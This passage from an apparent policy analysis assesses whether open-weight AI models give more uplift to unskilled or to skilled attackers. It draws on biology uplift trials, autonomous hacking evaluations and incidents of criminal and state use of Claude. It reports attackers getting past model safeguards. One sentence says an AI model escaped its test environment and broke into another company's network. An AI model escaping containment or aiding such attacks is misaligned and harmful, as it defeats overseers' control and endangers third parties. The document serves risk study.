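NTIA considered both kinds of attacker together, which avoided a policy that suited one and ignored the other. But its recommendation didn't settle which kind should trigger action, so officials following it would still have had to decide whether to respond first to a model that helped thousands of hobbyists a little or to one that helped a single foreign laboratory a lot.

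### What became of the order and the monitoring plan

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, about six months after NTIA published its report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did so in an order that revoked several of his predecessor's policies. NTIA's recommendations were only advice, so agencies could still follow them. Some of the work NTIA wanted has continued in some form. For instance, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models at hacking, which is the kind of comparison needed to measure the policymaking runway. But this doesn't show that the government adopted the whole plan.

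On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different kind of monitoring. It called for classified tests of AI systems' cyber abilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the formal decision, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

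Like NTIA's plan, the 2026 order relies on government tests of leading models. But NTIA wanted a list of many risks, each with its own threshold, and wanted developers' test results made public where possible. The 2026 order concentrates on cyberattacks, and its tests are secret. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in the government's priorities from AI safety to security. The earlier order referred to non-experts who want weapons, but the new criterion doesn't mention them and is about what a system can do in cyberspace. The 2026 order left officials to define "covered frontier model", so it didn't settle whether they should test for help to novices, skilled teams or both.

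In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't easily check how much of NTIA's approach it keeps or which attackers the testers have in mind.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. These gaps are more serious for open weights. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a closed model with advanced cyber abilities. No developer could carry out such an order for a model whose weights were already public. The companies behind the leading open models are Chinese and have little reason to volunteer their unreleased work for testing by an American intelligence agency.

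## What biology trials show about novices and experts

In 2024 NTIA believed that models gave non-experts no more help with weapons than the internet did. Researchers can test this with uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Trials published since then show large gains for novices on written test questions but little gain in the laboratory. Experts have taken part in far fewer trials, and apparently in no controlled trial of laboratory work.

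### The first trials

In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned parts of a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet and others had GPT-4 as well, and graders marked their answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. The experts gained more, as the strong-actor argument would predict, but the differences between people with and without GPT-4 were small enough to be due to chance.

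In a similar RAND study published the same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise the result as no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). But 15 teams are too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The teams also used ordinary public models and had trouble with refusals, which an attacker with open weights could remove.

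### Novices answering test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with later models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (This is a different Zhang from the one who compiled companies' descriptions of attackers.) Researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47, who could program, were each given either models or only the internet for longer computing tasks.

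In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but its 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

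On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The comparison favoured the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also doesn't show what the experts would have scored with models.

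The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using them scored 25 per cent. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of those who deferred less were probably rejecting good answers.

Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks. Both groups had received the scientific paper describing the solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' benefit because nobody had to search for it. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

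### Novices writing plans

In July 2026 Amazon published a larger trial of whether a model helps novices plan an attack. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 139 of these people worked on biology. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500. On the first day, 49 could use an unreleased model and 90 had only the internet. Half of the 90 came back on the second day to improve their plans with the model.

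Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon would call the uplift "material" only if the model improved at least one score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, in both new and revised plans. The model did not meet this threshold in biology. It did so only for radiological weapons, and Amazon says it changed the model before release. Yet the specialists judged the model's instruction to be of expert quality in 19 per cent of the biology cases, so good instruction didn't reliably produce a better plan.

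Smaller trials have been less reassuring. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as notable, and say it contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

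The trials used different models and marking schemes, so their results are hard to compare. But the type of task probably explains part of the difference between Amazon's result and the large gains on test questions. A model can often give the right answer to a test question in one reply, while a plan has many parts that must fit together, and a single mistake can ruin it.

### Novices in the laboratory

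The non-profit Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it.

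Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

Despite this result, the models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. About 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded at keeping cells alive, one of the core tasks, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

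Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices modestly with lab work, and may not have helped them at all.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12 per cent of participants to complete the core tasks without models and 27 per cent to complete them with models. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed unaided and how much the models would help. This is a reason to be cautious about other estimates of biological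 risk, many of which depend on similar experts.

### Why the gain shrinks at the bench

A novice may not recognise a bad answer. In the test-question trial, when novices using models said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. A wrong answer loses one mark in a written test but can spoil weeks of work in a laboratory.

The models also made mistakes that the novices couldn't correct. In one of the harder laboratory tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Deferring to the model was risky in this task, although it had worked well in the written tests.

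Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants with and without access to models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. During the trial, those with access came to think the models were less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Success also depends on the number of tasks. More than two-thirds of the participants with models kept cells alive, but only about one in 19 completed all three core tasks.

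Better use of the models might have produced larger gains. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to keep cells alive, so more use alone would not have been enough.

### Whether knowledge is the barrier

The weak-actor argument is that lack of skill stops most would-be attackers and that an open model removes this barrier. The laboratory trial supports the first claim in biology, since only about one novice in 17 completed the core tasks, even with a working laboratory, the right materials and eight weeks. The trial gives little support to the second claim, because models did not raise that share.

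"Knowledge" can mean the facts in a textbook or the judgment and practice needed to use them. Both groups could look up the facts, so most of the failures probably came from a lack of judgment and practice. But practice is sometimes easier to get than specialists assume. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle to keep cells alive without a teacher, yet more than half of those with only the internet learned to do it. If online videos already teach such skills, the risk from them already exists and a new model adds less to it.

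A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial was also harder than real life in some ways, because participants couldn't study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. Someone who made faster progress might eventually succeed if they kept going. Saving time could also increase the number of attackers, if Righetti is right about how easily they give up.

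In an earlier estimate, Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, imagined an AI coach that made science graduates eleven times as likely to be able to make a virus. The trial's pooled analysis estimated that mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by a factor of between 0.69 and 2.35, so they were probably much less helpful than the coach he imagined.

Later models may help novices more. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the practical virology test by itself, compared with 22 per cent for experts without models. That score doesn't show how much the model would help a novice with lab work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The best evidence will therefore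 usually be about models that have already been replaced by better ones.

### What experts gain

The strong-actor argument needs evidence about people who already have the skills that novices lack. The table shows where that evidence is missing.

| Participants | Test questions | Written plans | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and students | Large gain | Mixed results; no material gain in the largest trial | No significant gain on the main measure |
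| Biologists with doctorates | Tested without models, for comparison | No significant gain in 2024; a clear gain in a small 2026 trial | Apparently no controlled trial |

In the small 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience wrote a plan for a difficult piece of virology. Anthropic gave twelve of them Mythos Preview and gave six only internet access. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the work fail. The group with the model wrote significantly better plans, but those plans still averaged 4.3 of these errors, and nobody produced a complete plan.

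Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors when it wrote plans without the biologists, so their expertise added little. This weakens the claim that skilled people get much more out of a model, at least for written plans. Expertise might matter more in a laboratory, where someone has to notice that an experiment is going wrong.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much Mythos Preview could help with a biological or chemical attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. If so, ratings by experts may exaggerate how much less skilled people gain.

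In June 2026 Anthropic reported a stronger result from an exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

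This fits the argument that a model helps most when a capable group lacks only a specialist in the relevant field. But only six teams took part, all of them had the model, and nobody tested their designs in a laboratory.

No published trial has reproduced the conditions of a state programme, with its own laboratories, private data and years to work, so claims about such programmes rest mainly on companies' judgments. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang's paper on attacker profiles. The company added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible". This statement is mainly about the limits of testing and is not evidence that the model provides such help.

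By June Anthropic went further, judging that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also concluded that the model was too weak at generating original ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. This assessment directly supports the strong-actor position and comes from a company that had tested its model extensively, but it is a judgment based on small exercises and the opinions of specialists.

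Trials with novices can't show how much a model helps experts. Experts start closer to a dangerous level of ability, so they probably need less help to reach it. A model could therefore make a skilled team much more dangerous while novices with the same model were still failing at lab work. METR recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now, because these trials will be much harder to design and run.

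Insiders are also missing from the trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that people who already work in a laboratory can bypass checks on identity, permission and activity that would stop an outsider. An angry technician acting alone has little money and no organisation, but has training, equipment and materials. Lack of advice may be a bigger obstacle for such a person than it was for the novices in Active Site's trial.

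### How far the results carry over to open models

Most of this evidence comes from closed models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven leading developers and listed only one uplift trial, by Anthropic. It left out OpenAI's 2024 study. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which have all published weights. The 2023 MIT event with Llama 2 had no comparison group.

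The novice results probably still apply to many open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss study found that an open model from August 2025 was about as good at biology as o3, which participants in both the test-question trial and the laboratory trial could use. The best open models have improved since then, so these trials may understate how much one could help a novice today.

Safeguards also did little to hinder participants in either trial. Hong and colleagues had the safety filters turned off. In the test-question trial, 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, though they were answering exam questions rather than openly asking for a weapon. If closed models already gave novices this help, publishing the weights of an equally capable model in mid-2025 would have added little to what novices could do on paper.

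That has become less true as developers have tightened access. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biology requests and pass many of them to a weaker model. An open model of similar ability would give a novice answers that Fable 5 withholds. Whether those answers would lead to success in a laboratory is still unknown.

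The results apply less well to capable groups, because the trials did not test what such a group could do by retraining an open model on its own data. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve.

The most powerful states may not need an open release. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

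## What cyberattacks show about numbers and skill

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers rely mostly on trials and estimates. Cyberattacks happen every day, so there are also records of actual losses. Ordinary crime accounts for most of the money lost in a typical year, though the records don't show how skilled the criminals were. AI models can now carry out long attacks without human help, and as that ability spreads, an attacker's own skill will matter less.

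### Losses from ordinary crime and from states

Victims of online crime reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The centre also counted scams involving AI for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of almost $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses.

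NotPetya is the usual example of a very costly attack by a state. Russian military hackers released this destructive software against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, roughly half of the losses victims reported to the FBI for 2025 alone. One attack on that scale per decade would average $1 billion a year, about a twentieth of the 2025 total.

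Both figures are incomplete. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. The FBI data include only $32.3 million in losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. These losses come from more than 3,600 complaints, so they average less than $9,000 each. Many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs (Security Point Break, 2026). The count of AI scams probably misses people who never realised that a voice or a letter was fake. The estimate for NotPetya covers economic damage, but states also steal military plans and prepare to sabotage power stations, and that harm is hard to measure in money.

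The record suggests that many ordinary crimes cost more in a typical year than rare attacks by states. But these totals are sorted by type of crime, not by the criminal's skill, so they don't show whether weak actors cause most of the loss. One man with a telephone might run a false investment scheme, but so might a gang with hundreds of employees. A well-organised gang, which is a strong actor by the definitions used here, can commit thousands of frauds.

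### Trials that separate novices from experts

Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reported an early trial that compared people of different skill. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in hacking and half not. Each spent one session on a hacking challenge using only the internet, then tried a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Meta's open model Llama 3 405B. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model.

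This is weak evidence that the model gave no help, because 31 people in each group are too few to detect a modest gain. Everyone used the model in the second session, so practice may also have affected the results. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because open models have become much better at hacking since 2024.

Few later trials separate people by skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one person with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience, who used a set of AI hacking tools on problems from a competition. This novice solved four of the five challenges for which the study gives a comparison with ordinary competitors. The result gives some support to the weak-actor argument, but the novice was also the researcher, and one person's results can't show how much of the success was due to AI. The novice's engineering background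 was also a considerable advantage over most of the public.

AISI instead tests models on their own, using tasks graded by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks in its July 2026 comparison, 18 suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require at least ten. AISI found that at all four levels, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

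AISI's result suggests that open models are close behind closed ones even on work that once took a professional. If they had caught up only on the easy tasks, publishing them would mostly help people with little skill. GLM-5.2 might now let a data analyst do an expert's task, and it might help an expert finish the same task a little sooner, but a test of the model alone can't measure the uplift for either.

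### Which part of the risk AI changes

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models to fill this gap with estimates. They asked experts, most of them simulated, how each quantity in the harm formula would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on a hacking test. They then combined many random draws from these answers to get a range for the total harm.

The models cover all five of RAND's levels of attacker:

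| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| Proficient individuals | Data theft; breaking into networks to sell the access |
| Criminal gangs | Knocking services offline; ransomware against small firms and large ones |
| Leading state services, in ordinary operations | Sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites |
| Leading state services, in top-priority operations | Espionage |

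No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the nine. Murray and colleagues found the largest gains in three stages of an attack: getting into a network, running malicious software there and doing the final damage. The gains within each stage varied a great deal.

The largest estimated proportional rise in harm was in phishing by amateurs, which depends on deceiving people. But neither of the study's two tests measures deception. One consists of 40 problems from hacking contests, and the other of 40 real software flaws. The experts had to guess how much better a model would be at writing a convincing email from how well it could exploit a flaw. Their estimate for phishing is therefore less reliable than their estimates for attacks that depend on software.

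The nine human experts also disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This makes it hard to settle the dispute with such a model, because the weak-actor argument depends largely on how many people would try, and the strong-actor argument largely on how much damage each success does.

Murray and colleagues also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking power stations or water systems. This was a sensible way to reduce the work in 2025, but it means their models can't show what would happen if AI gave amateurs enough help to carry out such attacks.

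### When the model does the work

A year later that assumption is harder to defend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which two closed OpenAI models had to break into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak path for a model to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built Zero Energy without one, spent five months on it and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

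| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to paying customers. Testing without safeguards is a poor guide to what the public can do with a closed model, but it would be a fair test of an open model because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

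OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety policy, and AISI's results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach this level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when the user gives it "only a high level desired goal".

Weak actors usually fail because one step is too hard for them. If the model completes all the steps itself, a novice's chance of success is close to an expert's. The expert still does better wherever the model fails and a person has to take over. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones in the company's tests, but none in the top "Elite" category. Attackers therefore still need skilled people for some work.

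An attacker also needs money. At $168 a run, a person with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs, and a gang with $1 million could pay for about 6,000. If they all used the model equally well, a hundred amateurs with $10,000 each could together make as many attempts as the gang. Strong actors would still have other advantages, because an attacker has to choose a victim worth attacking, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest, and an experienced gang already knows how.

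Running the model well may also take skill. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger depends increasingly on the whole system, including the tools and software that direct the model, and that judging models alone substantially understates it. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it benefits if the threat looks large, but the point is plausible. If so, people who can build that software have an advantage, at least until somebody shares it.

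An attack can happen without a human attacker. According to Booz Allen, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened when an AI model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and got into another company's network. "Weak" and "strong" describe people and groups, so neither word fits this case well.

### How soon open models could do the same

Nobody can download the Astra models, so for now OpenAI can screen who uses them. Barry estimates that the best open model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the lag holds, an open model of similar ability will be available around May or June 2027.

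The short lag AISI measured between open and closed models may not hold. AISI warned in July that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps in closed ones. The lag was also longer for whole attacks than for single tasks. On a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while the lag on the graded tasks was four months. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But if the difference is real, open models are further behind at working alone, which is the ability that matters most to an unskilled user.

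A constant lag in months can mean a wide gap in ability when progress is fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if an open model is six to seven months behind a closed one, the closed model can handle tasks about two and a half times as long.

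Open models can already do some of this work alone and cheaply. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 carried out its attacks on Firefox without human help. Firefox has about 200 million users, and a victim would only have had to load a web page. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with comparable closed models, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far.

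Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases malicious people's ability to hack, but that defenders can benefit from it too. To benefit, defenders need staff to fix the flaws the model finds.

If an open model reaches the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, money and intent will limit attackers more than skill does. This would strengthen the claim that open weights remove a barrier for unskilled people, but we still wouldn't know how many of them want to break into a network. An intelligence service that already has good hackers might gain only modestly, since the model would mostly let it attack more targets with the same staff. A gang that has money and experience of extortion but few good programmers could gain more than either unskilled people or an intelligence service.

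### More flaws and more attacks

If a lack of skill had been the main thing holding attackers back, better models should already have led to more attacks. Counts of software flaws can mislead on this point. Suppose, for illustration, that recorded flaws rose from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year, while attackers still exploited 1 per cent of them. One could conclude that AI had made flaws much easier to find without making criminals any more likely to use them.

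But if the total number of flaws doubled and attackers used the same share of them, they would have used 1,000 flaws instead of 500. Such figures still wouldn't measure the number of victims, because criminals can use one flaw against a single company or thousands. The later count might also rise, since people sometimes discover an attack long after it happened.

Ordinary criminals seem to have had little need for new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that attackers already use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack, but that by September he had not seen a rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws. He says this is because flaws several years old still work well enough, and criminals want easy money and won't do extra work until they have to. So a model that is very good at finding new flaws may give little help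 to a criminal who has plenty of old ones.

This weakens the idea that lack of skill is what limits cybercrime, at least for opportunists. It is less reassuring about models that can carry out an entire attack, because Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to do that and save them work. His argument also doesn't apply to an intelligence service that wants to enter one particular, well-defended network, where an old flaw may not help.

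The situation may have begun to change in the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October". Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month. Lambert cautions that cryptocurrency firms have a long history of such thefts, so the case is weak evidence of new harm from AI. He also takes reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people had begun to fix problems. The strain could also mean that the teams were close to the point where they couldn't respond to further attacks, and one month of news isn't enough to show which reading is right.

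### An unskilled criminal and a state group

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to create ransomware and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that the seller could not have produced working software without the model. One weak actor with a model was therefore able to supply others, who may have needed even less skill.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Booz Allen calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The group presumably could have attacked some of these organisations with its own staff, so Claude probably helped mainly by adding speed and scale.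 Claude also made mistakes that an experienced team is better able to catch, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

Both cases involved a closed model, so they are not evidence of marginal risk from open weights. They show that unskilled criminals and state groups could each get past a closed model's safeguards in 2025. Anthropic could then study what the attackers had done, close their accounts and warn the victims, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running an open model on their own machines.

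In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects more attacks of this kind now that criminals can run capable models in private. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal world, and that a model that helps with many tasks at once could change it deeply. People who make the strong-actor argument tend to look for the one missing skill that a model supplies. If Saxe is right, this approach would underestimate the effect on ordinary gangs.

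Developers' reports don't show how often this already happens, because each company sees only the people who use its own service. Someone investigating a break-in may work out what the attacker did without learning which model, if any, they used. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. Whether open weights made that attack possible depends on which model the tools used and whether the hackers had another that would have worked as well.
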